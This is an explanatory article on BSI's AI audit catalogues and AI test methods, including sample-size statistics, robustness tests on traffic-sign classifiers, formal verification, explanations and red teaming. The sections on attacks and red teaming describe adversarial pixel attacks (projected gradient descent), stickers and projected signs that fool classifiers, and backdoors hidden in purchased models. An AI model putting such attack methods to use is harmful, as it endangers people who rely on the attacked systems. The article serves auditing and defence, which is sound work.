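Auditors need rules for gathering evidence and reporting on it, in addition to the criteria in the catalogues. BSI's *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*, the first C5 catalogue, names ISAE 3000 (Revised) as the audit standard. This international standard covers assurance on matters such as sustainability reports or security controls, rather than past financial statements. Auditors can examine a service against AIC4 in much the same way as against C5.

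Management first describes the service, including its models, data sources and the controls it uses to meet each criterion. A control may be technical, such as a password check, or procedural, such as a rule that two engineers must approve every new model. Management also declares in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable, and the auditor then checks whether this is true.

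Suppose management says that engineers run a robustness test before every model update. The auditor can ask the engineers how they run it, read the test plan, check the test records for a sample of updates and rerun one test to see whether the result matches. The interviews and records mainly show whether the procedure exists and staff follow it. Only the rerun gives the auditor first-hand evidence about the model.

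In C5 practice, an auditor preparing a Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. The difference is large for AI services because providers change models so often. If a provider updated its model 240 times in a year and skipped the robustness test 12 times, a Type 1 auditor could find the procedure well designed without looking at any of the updates. A Type 2 auditor who examined 25 of them at random would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one skipped test.

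ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the controls met the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. C5 audits call for reasonable assurance.

Neither level describes how well the AI performs. An auditor can be highly confident that a provider measures its model's accuracy every month, even if that accuracy is only 60 per cent. BSI warns customers that an AIC4 report does not mean the service's robustness, performance or data quality is adequate for their purpose. It advises them to request both reports at the start and then regularly, for example once a year, and to analyse them in detail. BSI does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and there is no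 AIC4 certificate. Customers bear the risk if they miss a weakness described in a report.

### A robustness criterion in a bank

BSI then attached test methods to its requirements. The BSI slides that von Twickel presented in 2023 include 50 generic requirements or best practices for AI in vehicles. BSI derived some of them from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The slides also list test methods, such as stress tests, tests that draw on field experience, and fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause an error to see how the system reacts.

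In October 2023 BSI invited bids for a similar project on finance. The tender notice, BSI's *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), gave the contractor 22 months to draft criteria, specify methods, look for testing tools and try everything out on suitable use cases. BSI also asked for a record of open problems, so it evidently did not expect every criterion to be testable.

The finance catalogue followed on 2 June 2025. BSI published it in English because it is meant for banks and insurers throughout the EU. It contains the criteria, a process for applying them, and suggested methods and tools for technical tests and document checks. The accompanying study explains how the project developed and validated the criteria on real uses of AI in finance. According to the consultancy d-fine, it also shows how firms can apply the criteria from development to live operation.

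Iason (2025), another consultancy, names the ten areas as AI security and robustness, IT security, monitoring, performance, governance, human oversight, fairness, transparency, data quality and management, and development. D-fine's list is somewhat different and includes test methods and tools, but d-fine also describes these as parts of every criterion, so iason's list is probably the better guide to the catalogue's structure. Including fairness is a change from AIC4, which deals with bias only where it affects information security. BSI explained in AIC4 that it has no mandate to rule on ethical questions.

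A bank can assess itself or hire an external auditor. Either way, it first answers a questionnaire about the AI system's characteristics and risks, and the answers determine which criteria apply.

iason mentions corner cases, unusual inputs at the edge of what a system can handle, among the topics under robustness. The table follows one such case from the law to a verdict for a credit-scoring system. It uses the catalogue's structure, but the criterion and numbers are made up.

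| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies |
| Criterion | A typing error in the applicant's income changes no more than 2 per cent of the system's decisions |
| Method | Take 2,000 past applications, swap two digits of the income in each, and compare the decisions before and after |
| Tool | A program that makes the altered copies, runs both versions and counts the differences |
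| Evidence | The program, the test data, the version number of the model and a log of all 4,000 decisions |
| Verdict | Pass or fail, with the measured share of changed decisions |

The AI Act does not mention typing errors or set the 2 per cent limit. Someone at the bank has to decide whether typing errors are a realistic problem and how many changed decisions the bank can accept.

Now suppose the model changes its decision in 130 of the 2,000 cases, or 6.5 per cent, so it fails on its own. But the bank also runs an automatic check that compares the stated income with the applicant's account and sends doubtful cases to a loan officer. This check catches 100 of the 130 cases. The remaining 30 are 1.5 per cent of the total, so the system as a whole passes.

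Both results are correct, and the audit report should give both. The auditor also has to find out what happens to the 100 cases that reach a loan officer. If the officers approve whatever the model proposed, the check has corrected nothing. The auditor can't tell this from the log, and so needs the officers' instructions and a sample of their decisions. An audit therefore needs both technical tests and document checks. In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), published by the security firm usd, Stephan Neumann, who heads the firm's penetration testers, praises the catalogue for combining the two.

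### Generative AI in public offices

BSI's catalogue for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) in public administration is meant for federal bodies, although usd considers it usable elsewhere. The catalogue covers systems from development through operation to decommissioning, and includes guidance on risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

Decommissioning is easy to overlook. An authority that switches off a writing assistant may leave behind stored conversations, copies of citizens' letters and access rights to its file system. Someone has to delete the data and revoke the access rights, and an auditor can check that both were done.

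The quality of the output is harder to check. A credit-scoring system approves or rejects an application, so a program can count how often the answer changes. When an assistant summarises a citizen's letter, many different summaries may be acceptable. To make "the summary is correct" checkable, the authority could list the facts that must appear, such as the date, the request and any deadline, and count how many summaries leave one out. An omission rate of even 1 per cent may be too high for a deadline to appeal against a decision, but would hardly matter for a street name in a letter of thanks. The authority has to decide what rate to accept, because the catalogue is non-binding and, in usd's assessment, defines no thresholds.

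### QUAIDAL, from a principle to a number

A model trained on poor data can fail no matter how carefully its provider documents everything else. On 1 July 2025, BSI published a draft catalogue called QUAIDAL ("Qualitycriteria for AI Trainingdata in AI Lifecycle"), according to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025).

The draft has four levels, from top to bottom: ten abstract quality criteria, building blocks that describe what a criterion means for a dataset, measures that someone can carry out, and metrics and methods for checking the result. According to Computer & Automation's *Methodological Guide to Data Quality in AI Systems*, the aim is to translate the AI Act's abstract requirements into these concrete parts. heise online's *Data quality* counts 143 metrics and methods, an average of about 14 per criterion.

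One of the ten criteria is representativeness, which means that the training data reflect the situations in which the model will work. The AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", but does not define "sufficiently". According to heise online, the draft advises developers to record as many relevant characteristics of the target population as possible, weight subgroups deliberately and collect enough data to cover rare combinations.

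The waterworks whose model was trained on summer and autumn data can serve as an example. Suppose the developers have since added some winter and spring readings and now have 1,000 in total. The criterion is representativeness, the building block is coverage of the seasons, and the measure is to compare the share of each season in the data with its share of the year. Several metrics would suit this measure. The example uses total variation distance, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two distributions:

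distance = ½ × the sum of all gaps between the share in the data and the share of the year.

| Season | Share of the year | Readings | Share of the readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 25% | 100 | 10% | 15 points |
| Spring | 25% | 50 | 5% | 20 points |
| Summer | 25% | 450 | 45% | 20 points |
| Autumn | 25% | 400 | 40% | 15 points |

The gaps add up to 70 points, and the distance is half of that, 35 per cent. This means 350 of the 1,000 readings would have to come from a different season for the data to match the year.

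The developers could instead weight the existing data, counting each spring reading five times, each winter reading two and a half times, and each summer or autumn reading slightly more than half a time. The distance then falls to zero. But the data still include only 50 spring readings, and if one of them came from a faulty sensor, its error also counts five times. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 1,000 weighted readings are for many purposes only as informative as about 461 evenly spread ones. The draft's advice to collect enough data therefore matters as much as its advice on weighting.

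A provider can also make a poor data set look respectable by reporting only a favourable metric. Diversity is another of QUAIDAL's criteria, and one common measure of it, normalised entropy, is 100 per cent when all categories are equally frequent and 0 per cent when only one occurs. The same unweighted readings score about 80 per cent on this measure.

Metrics also can't reveal a characteristic that nobody recorded. If all 50 spring readings came from one unusually dry April, the table would look the same, and the model would still be unprepared for snowmelt. An engineer at the waterworks would know to split the spring readings by turbidity, but an outside auditor might not.

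BSI invited comments on QUAIDAL and provided the first version in two machine-readable repositories on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. Choosing this format may turn out to be one of its more useful decisions, because a developer can build the list into the software that prepares the data and run the checks every time the data change, not only when an auditor visits.

### A5, a baseline for every kind of AI

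In summer 2026, BSI published a draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the framework is for everyone along the AI value chain, including those who develop, provide, operate or oversee AI systems. Its audit method follows BSI's approach in C5 and uses ISAE 3000.

AIC4 offered criteria and an audit method for the trustworthiness of AI in 2021, but only for cloud services and with a narrower focus on information security. Usd writes that BSI is now providing both "for the first time", but only A5's scope is new. Its first criteria form a baseline module that doesn't depend on a particular technology or use. The baseline should therefore apply to a pump controller with a small built-in model, whose manufacturer has little use for a catalogue written for cloud services or banks.

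A criterion broad enough to suit pump controllers, credit scoring and chatbots can require the provider to define the conditions of use and test the system under them, but it cannot prescribe a test on 2,000 loan applications or a season's worth of turbidity readings. The modular design suggests that BSI could add such details in later modules for particular technologies or sectors, but usd does not name any planned modules. The finance catalogue and QUAIDAL would be obvious sources for them.

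BSI published the draft only in German and accepted comments until 31 August 2026. The criteria are provisional until BSI issues a final version. A company can still use the draft to find gaps in its procedures, even if the numbering and wording change later. Writing individual draft criteria into a multi-year contract would be risky.

### Good systems or good files?

The catalogues are voluntary, but buyers can ask for an audit report, and this may be enough where they have bargaining power. A large bank can probably insist on a report, but a waterworks with 12 employees probably has to accept the service without one.

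Nicole Trebel, a consultant at usd, recommends the finance and administration catalogues as templates for internal guidelines, but criticises them for defining no specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. She contrasts them with standards from ISO/IEC and the US standards institute NIST. Her criticism is only partly fair, because BSI does suggest methods and describes a process for applying the finance catalogue, though companies can choose easier methods than those suggested. The contrast with NIST is also weaker than she suggests, because NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lets organisations decide how much risk to accept. She is right about the thresholds, and although usd sells help with setting them, companies without specialist staff would need outside help anyway.

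*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) offers a way to judge whether the criteria are good enough for an audit. It defines audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly satisfy, and lists the qualities ISAE 3000 requires of them: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. A criterion is reliable here if different auditors who apply it in similar circumstances reach consistent results.

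Auditors can easily disagree about a requirement to take "suitable measures" for explainability. One may accept a page in the user manual, while another expects an explanation of every decision. The criterion on typing errors is much more consistent, because two auditors with the same model, data and program would count the same changed decisions. But it may be less relevant. If applicants rarely mistype their income but often leave out a second job, the bank's test misses the more common error.

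The criteria must be satisfied jointly, so a bank that meets 95 of 97 applicable criteria falls short. This makes the questionnaire at the start important, because the bank's answers determine which criteria apply. If the bank describes its system as simpler or less risky than it is, some criteria drop out before the auditor has looked at anything. An auditor should therefore check the answers to the questionnaire before turning to the criteria.

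*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that document-based audits at a single point in time cannot keep pace with AI agents, because the agents' behaviour varies and organisations deploy them in many places at once. This is a serious objection to a Type 1 report. A Type 2 report partly answers it because the auditor examines a whole period, but the customer still receives the results afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers developers of the most advanced models, recommends automated procedures where feasible, so that auditors can keep monitoring a system as it changes. It also recommends that auditors make sure tests measure what they claim to measure and reflect real conditions of use.

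BSI leaves so much open partly because a cloud provider does not know what each customer will do with its service. AIC4 therefore requires the provider to disclose information about the service and leaves the judgement to the customer. BSI also considers the science unsettled, and a fixed limit for a property that nobody can yet measure well would create false confidence.

These are good reasons not to set one pass mark for everybody, but they do not justify vague disclosure. Under AIC4, providers should tell customers how far they ensure robustness. They could give a measured error rate or a general assurance, but only the error rate helps a customer decide. Where the use is known, a threshold is also possible, as in BSI's audit of the traffic-sign classifier. Future A5 modules could at least require providers to state their threshold before the test and publish the measured result next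 to it.

For now, an auditor's positive opinion also does little to establish legal compliance. As Trebel points out, BSI describes meeting the finance catalogue's criteria only as a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act.

### What the financial supervisor expects

Banks and insurers also answer to BaFin, which takes a different approach to AI based on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA requires financial firms to manage the risks of their information and communication technology. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, dated 18 December 2025, explains how DORA applies to AI. Only about two of its 38 pages deal with testing.

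According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BaFin wants firms to test AI systems like their other IT systems, test more critical systems more deeply, and verify that each one is fit for its purpose. It does not want a separate regime for AI. BaFin considers generative AI harder to test because the models are complex and outside suppliers update them often. In the credit-scoring example, a passed test may no longer apply once the supplier has replaced the model, even if the bank has changed nothing.

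| | BSI's finance catalogue | BaFin's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does this AI system meet the criteria? | Does the firm control the IT risks of its AI? |
| Testing | Methods and tools for each criterion | Scope and depth according to criticality |
| Prominent topics | Robustness, fairness, transparency, human oversight | Management responsibility, suppliers, incidents, secure removal |
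| Legal background | AI Act, with references to DORA | DORA |
| Binding? | No | No, but it explains binding law |

A bank that follows only the catalogue could test its credit model thoroughly but have no plan for leaving its cloud provider. If it follows only BaFin's guidance, it could have excellent contracts and incident reports but no agreed way to measure whether typing errors change the model's decisions. According to d-fine, the catalogue refers to DORA, so a bank can use the catalogue's criteria to organise part of the testing BaFin expects.

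BaFin's guidance is likely to influence banks more than BSI's catalogues do. The lawyers expect supervisors to use it as a benchmark in practice, although it is not legally binding. BaFin can ask a bank how it tested an AI system that supports a critical function, and the bank must be able to answer. Outside finance, no comparable supervisor backs BSI's catalogues by checking how AI in particular is tested.

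## Which test methods exist, and how much does a passed test prove?

BSI's catalogues suggest test methods, but a bank or waterworks also needs to know how much a passed test proves. An auditor can examine the procedures around an AI system, known as controls, or test the system itself. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), a framework for verifying compliance with the EU's AI Act, sorts both controls and tests by whether they concern the data, the model, the processes or the final product. A model can often be wrong even when staff follow every control. Testing is more direct, but the evidence it provides differs by method.

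| Method | What the tester gets | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test on independent data | An upper limit on the failure rate | Conditions missing from the sample |
| Test with natural disturbances | The share of inputs that the model still handles in rain, noise or poor light | Disturbances that nobody included |
| Test with adversarial inputs | Accuracy under a particular attack | Other and stronger attacks |
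| Formal verification | A proof for every input in a limited region | Everything outside that region |
| Red teaming | A list of weaknesses that specialists found | Weaknesses they did not find |
| Monitoring in use | Signs that performance is changing | Failures that happen before anyone notices |

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a waterworks operator wants to be confident that its chlorine-dosing model gets the dose badly wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A tester draws cases at random from real operation and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the model passes *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass 100 cases in a row 37 per cent of the time, so passing 100 cases is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

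The tester therefore chooses *n* so that a model right at the limit would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time, which is the meaning of 95 per cent confidence here:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time needed at ten independent cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 8 years |

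The number of tests is close to 3 divided by *p*, so a limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many tests. Even the limit in the last row may be too lax. At a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, a model that sets the dose once a minute would get about one of its 10,080 decisions wrong each week.

A test with no failures allowed also rejects many good models. If the limit is 1 per cent and a model's true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the model has only a 74 per cent chance of passing all 299 cases. If the tester allows one failure, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and the number of cases needed rises from 299 to 473. The same model then has a 92 per cent chance of passing.

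The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. If the tester plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then carries on to 473, a model at the limit would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Repeated attempts by a supplier raise the chance of a wrongful pass even more. If a supplier submits 20 versions that all fail 1 per cent of the time, and tests each on 299 fresh cases, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tested before the one that passed.

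### Where do the test cases come from?

The formula holds only if the test cases are independent draws from the conditions in which the model will operate. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper written for the testing company TÜV Austria, presents an audit method built around this requirement. TÜV Austria has developed an audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019.

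The provider first defines the application domain, the situations the system is meant for. The definition must cover the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a procedure for drawing new test cases. For the waterworks, the provider might limit the model to river water between 0 and 25 degrees and to one type of turbidity sensor, and have the tester pick random hours spread over a whole year. Another auditor could repeat the test by following the same procedure.

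The provider then sets minimum performance requirements according to the risk, and an auditor uses statistical tests on cases from the defined domain to check whether the system meets them. Schweighofer and colleagues mention a supplier's claim that a model detects defects with 99.5 per cent accuracy. By the formula above, an auditor would need 598 cases without an error to confirm that claim at 95 per cent confidence.

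Independence is hard to achieve. The waterworks could collect 299 readings in five hours by taking one a minute, but they would all come from the same river on the same day, and the last reading would add almost no information to the first. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found pictures from one video sequence in both the training data and the test data. The pictures were in different files but looked nearly the same, so the model had in effect been trained on test pictures. Other developers processed all their data together before splitting off the test set. Scaling every reading by the average of the whole data set, for example, lets the test readings influence the training.

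The auditors also found that some developers had trained and tested their systems only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although customers would use them throughout Europe. Some test sets were too small to support a firm conclusion. TÜV Austria earns money from such audits, and its certificate is not part of an accredited scheme or of the assessment that the AI Act requires. But the mistakes its auditors found are ordinary statistical ones, and a customer can check for most of them by asking where and when the supplier collected the test data.

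Keeping the test data secret prevents some of these problems. An expert group of the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization has worked on procedures for testing medical AI on undisclosed data before clinical trials, according to *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022). This white paper came from a workshop that BSI organised with the TÜV association and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI.

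Conditions can drift after a test, so that the sample no longer represents the cases the model handles. If the waterworks tests its model in a dry year and the next spring brings heavy floods, the 299 cases are still independent, but they all come from dry conditions. The test therefore can't show whether the failure rate during the floods is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

Passing a random test is also weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who runs 29,956 random cases has only a 3 per cent chance of finding a failure, so the model will probably pass the strictest test in the table. An attacker who finds one of the failing inputs can reuse it and make the model fail every time.

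### Tilted signs, noise and stickers

Since a random sample contains few rare conditions, testers also create them on purpose. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes BSI's first attempt at this, made in 2020 with traffic signs. The researchers trained two neural networks on 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes and kept another 12,630 for testing. One network, built on a model that already recognised everyday objects, correctly classified 99.0 per cent of the unaltered test pictures. The other, which was smaller and trained only on traffic signs, correctly classified 97.4 per cent.

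The researchers then rotated, shifted, darkened and blurred the pictures, among other changes. For each kind of change, they calculated a robustness score, the share of pictures that the network labels correctly under every variation within a set range. A score of 86.5 per cent for rotations up to 15 degrees would mean that the network mislabelled the other 13.5 per cent of pictures at one or more angles in that range. It might still label those pictures correctly at most other angles, so the score is stricter than an ordinary error rate and does not predict how many tilted signs a car would misread.

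| Change to the picture | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise, rotation, brightness or hue | At least 93.9% robust for both networks |
| A few pixels, by any amount | More than a third of pictures not robust for the smaller network |
| All pixels, by a small amount | About half robust for the smaller network, almost none for the more accurate one |
| Shifting the sign | 94.7% robust |
| Rescaling the sign | 93.0% robust |
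| Shifting and rescaling together | 85.5% robust |

The network with the better accuracy on clean pictures did far worse when all the pixels changed slightly, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed its main weakness. A sign on a real road may also be tilted, dirty and half in shadow at once, and the last three rows of the table show why testing one disturbance at a time is not enough. If shifting and rescaling affected the network independently, about 88 per cent of the pictures (0.947 × 0.930) should have survived both. Only 85.5 per cent did, and most of the other pairs tested also lowered the score.

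Tests using generic image changes also missed problems specific to traffic signs. Both networks were robust when the whole picture became brighter or darker, but much less so when some parts became brighter and others darker, as happens when sunlight falls through trees. Their robustness to stickers on the sign was very low. Designing these tests required knowledge of roads, and a pass shows robustness only to the disturbances tested.

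The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues trained their networks with very limited resources and expected carmakers' models to be more robust. The procedure remains more relevant, particularly its use of failures to improve the model. The researchers looked for what the misread pictures had in common, such as direct sunlight, and suggested adding more such pictures to the training data.

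### BSI's trial audit with ZF

BSI next tried to turn such tests into an audit. According to B2B Cyber Security, it worked with the car-parts company ZF for twelve months on a project called AIMobilityAuditPrep. The aim, according to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), was to develop generic requirements, test methods and tools for the risks of AI in vehicles, limited to certain aspects. The project produced the 50 requirements in von Twickel's slides and tried out three of them in simulation.

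Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues compared ten uses of AI in vehicles to choose the example for *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. They considered safety relevance, complexity, exposure to attack, required resources and how far the results would apply elsewhere. Lane keeping and the detection of other road users were also finalists and matter more for safety, but the team chose an assistant that shows traffic signs to the driver because it was simpler to test. That was a sensible place to start, but successfully auditing a display is limited evidence that auditors could handle a system that steers.

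For each requirement, the auditors first fixed any open parameters and justified them, then described the procedure and finally gave a verdict.

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Measured accuracy in simulated heavy rain and under attack | Failed both tests |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Source code, documents and the data | Passed |
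| The model's decisions are explained | Heat maps of 60 pictures per class | Passed |

The model's accuracy in heavy rain was about 79 per cent on 2,580 pictures. The margin of error is roughly 1.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain why the model missed the 90 per cent limit. But the auditors used a program that draws rain onto clear pictures instead of photographing signs in the rain, and they said that experts would have to judge whether the drops are realistic. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but would not show whether the drops are realistic. Schweighofer and colleagues later listed a similar shortcut among the typical mistakes they found, in which developers simulated operating conditions with filters instead of collecting real pictures.

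The result also depends on the mix of signs. The number 2,580 is exactly 60 for each of the 43 classes, which suggests that the auditors weighted every class equally. Equal weighting helps find a class that the model handles badly, but because drivers see some signs far more often than others, the result is not the share of signs a driver would see displayed wrongly in the rain.

A successor project, AIMobilityAudit, was due to run until September 2024 with ZF and the security testing company TÜViT. Von Twickel said in 2023 that its aims included applying the requirements to industrial systems, checking how well current defences work and writing a technical guideline for vehicle approval. BSI submitted such a guideline to a United Nations working party on automated vehicles in January 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*. The timing and subject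 suggest that it came out of the project. Its title, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), suggests that BSI now offers manufacturers a procedure for working out requirements for their own systems rather than one fixed list for all vehicles.

### Searching for the worst input

In the trial audit's attack test, the auditors used projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error and reduces the total change if it exceeds a fixed limit.

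The model's accuracy of about 21 per cent in this test means little without the attack's budget, which Alagarswamy and colleagues set at 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack can change a pixel by almost a third of the full range, which a person would probably notice. The same model would probably have scored higher with a smaller budget. The tester also has to state how many steps the attack took and whether the attacker could see inside the model. Two suppliers who both advertise 80 per cent accuracy under attack may have passed tests of very different difficulty.

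A good result shows only that the attack used in the test failed, and it can fail because it was unsuited to the model. For example, if a supplier has made the model's response to small input changes erratic, the attack software cannot calculate which direction of change is harmful and fails, while an attacker using another method may succeed. In a serious test, the tester should therefore design an attack for the specific defence rather than run only a standard program.

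Attacks in the physical environment are harder to carry out than digital ones, but Alagarswamy and colleagues consider them the greater threat and the more important to test against. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes attacks that project a traffic sign onto a wall or show one on an electronic billboard, without altering any real sign. A test of the classifier alone cannot reveal the resulting error, because the model may classify the image correctly while the car responds to it as if it were a real sign.

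BSI also commissioned or carried out three broader studies under the name *Security of AI-Systems*, which it uses for its advice and for developing test criteria. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), the study on neural networks, gives guidelines for certification and verification, and for defences against adversarial inputs, poisoning, backdoors and attacks that extract private information. According to BSI's *Project P464*, another study covers outside data and pre-trained models, and the third covers rule-based systems and hybrids of rules and neural networks. The study on outside data is the most relevant to operators who buy models, because a bought model may contain a backdoor that ordinary tests miss.

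### Can anyone prove that a model is robust?

In formal verification, the tester defines a region of inputs, such as every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent. A program then tries to prove that the model gives the right answer for every input in that region, instead of testing only a sample.

One common technique is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a tiny model computes the score 3*a* − 2*b* from two sensor readings and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. If *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the score cannot fall below 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.5. The model therefore raises the alarm for all of the infinitely many combinations within these ranges, including those that are never tested.

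The technique can also fail to prove something that is true. Suppose the alarm threshold is 1.7 and *b* is always exactly 0.5 below *a*. The score then equals *a* + 1 and never falls below 1.9, so the alarm always sounds. But the calculation with ranges treats *a* and *b* as independent, so it still gives a minimum of 1.5 and can't prove that the alarm always sounds. In a network with many layers, such overestimates build up. A failed verification therefore doesn't show that the model is faulty.

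In 2021, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues found that the available methods did not scale to the large networks used in practice. Most handled only small changes to individual pixels, and even a simple rotation was difficult. A tester can therefore prove a property that hardly matters and gain false confidence from it. For example, a tester might prove that changing each pixel by up to 1 per cent cannot make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. That proof would be valid, but it would not cover a sticker on the sign, which changes a few pixels completely.

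Researchers are still working on how to verify AI systems. The science news service idw reports that a German competition for secure and robust neural AI, with BSI staff on the jury, began in April 2023 and is planned to last five years. Its topics include verifying both models and whole systems. For now, formal verification is most promising for small models with few inputs, so it suits a waterworks model that reads ten sensors better than a car model that processes camera images.

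### Do explanations help an auditor?

The traffic-sign model also passed a test of its explanations. The auditors required its decisions to depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape. They examined 60 random pictures from each class using Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of a picture that most influence the model's decision. These parts lay in the centre of the picture, where the sign is.

BSI argued in 2025 that after-the-fact explanations like these can mislead an assessor. In its own trial audit, the pictures were cut-outs with the sign in the middle, so even a poor model might have concentrated on the centre. A heat map also shows which part of a picture influenced a model's output, but not what the model recognised there. The classifier in the audit passed this test but failed in simulated rain and under attack.

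Schweighofer and colleagues list almost the same case among the typical mistakes in their audits. Developers become overconfident because an explanation program highlights the centre of the object. They also object when suppliers show users an explanation as a sign that a prediction is trustworthy. Suppliers should instead estimate the prediction's uncertainty. A provider who chooses the explanation method and the examples can also, deliberately or not, choose ones that look convincing.

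One good reply from supporters of explainability is that explanations help developers find errors even if they cannot prove that none exist. Schweighofer and colleagues themselves want developers to use explanations to discover likely failures and leaks between training and test data. At the waterworks whose crew cleaned a sensor every Monday, a list of influential inputs with the day of the week near the top would expose the problem immediately.

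The other option is to choose a model that people can understand from the start. At the 2021 workshop, researchers from Vienna and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a lane-keeping system whose control network has only 19 artificial neurons, and they could identify what each neuron contributed to a steering decision. This removes much, but not all, of the need for explanations after the fact, because a conventional image-processing network still turns the camera picture into 32 values for the small network, and that part is harder to understand.

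An auditor can reconcile these positions by using explanations as a reason to fail a model but not to pass it. If the heat maps show that a classifier relies on the trees behind the sign, something is wrong. If they show that it relies on the sign, the auditor has learned little, unless the same program produces visibly worse heat maps for a model the auditor has deliberately spoiled. This comparison takes little effort and would have made the trial audit more convincing.

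### Is AI red teaming just software testing?

In red teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to make a system fail. They search where they expect weaknesses, so their results don't give a failure rate, and a high number of findings may reflect the team's skill rather than a weak system. Repeating each attack matters when a model's outputs vary, because an attack that works in 2 per cent of attempts has a 36 per cent chance of failing all 50 times a team tries it.

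American authorities abbreviate testing, evaluation, verification and validation to TEVV. Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming*, an article for CISA, that AI red teaming is part of TEVV for AI, which is itself part of the TEVV that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. They reject three supposed differences between AI and other software.

The first concerns safety. Ordinary software can kill people too, as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did in the 1980s. Its fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such faults are hard to reproduce and locate. Spring and Bawa then discuss reliability in unfamiliar situations, which engineers also have to test in car brake software. They also argue that all software is unpredictable to some degree. In 2021, for example, a flaw in the popular web server NGINX meant an attacker could gain complete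 control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of network input.

They add that, in practice, a company that treats AI testing as entirely new may set up a second department, defect list and approval process, and then repeat mistakes that software testers learned to avoid long ago.

Learned systems break some of the assumptions behind ordinary software tests. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) explained that a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and that a tester cannot read its rules the way they can read those of an ordinary program.

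The difference is clearest when a tester finds a fault. Web server engineers can find the faulty lines, correct them and read the surrounding code to judge what else the correction affects. Neural network developers usually have to retrain the network with additional examples. Retraining can change millions of parameters at once, so the network may resist the attack but misread a sign it used to recognise. Earlier test results no longer apply, so the developers have to repeat the tests.

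Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem as showing that nobody can prove non-trivial properties of computer programs "in general". This supports their argument less than it seems to, because the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is correct, and they have done so for some safety-critical software. Comparable proofs for large neural networks are much further off.

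Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires "some adaptation" and new tools, which narrows the dispute. They are right that an operator should have one process for releasing software, and that the people who test the network should also test the model. But the operator has to add steps that a conventional test plan lacks, such as checking where the training data came from, attacking the model's inputs and repeating the full set of tests after each retraining. Running the usual security scan on the server that hosts the model is not enough adaptation, because it doesn't test the model itself.

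### Testing after the test

Once the model is in use, the operator has to check whether it still performs as it did in testing. Schweighofer and colleagues describe two kinds of change that companies often fail to detect. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the river becomes colder and muddier. Software can detect this at once by comparing new readings with the training data. In concept drift, the correct output for the same inputs changes. If the waterworks switches to a weaker chlorine solution, every sensor reading looks normal, but each dose is too small. The operator can detect this error only by measuring the result, such as the chlorine level further downstream.

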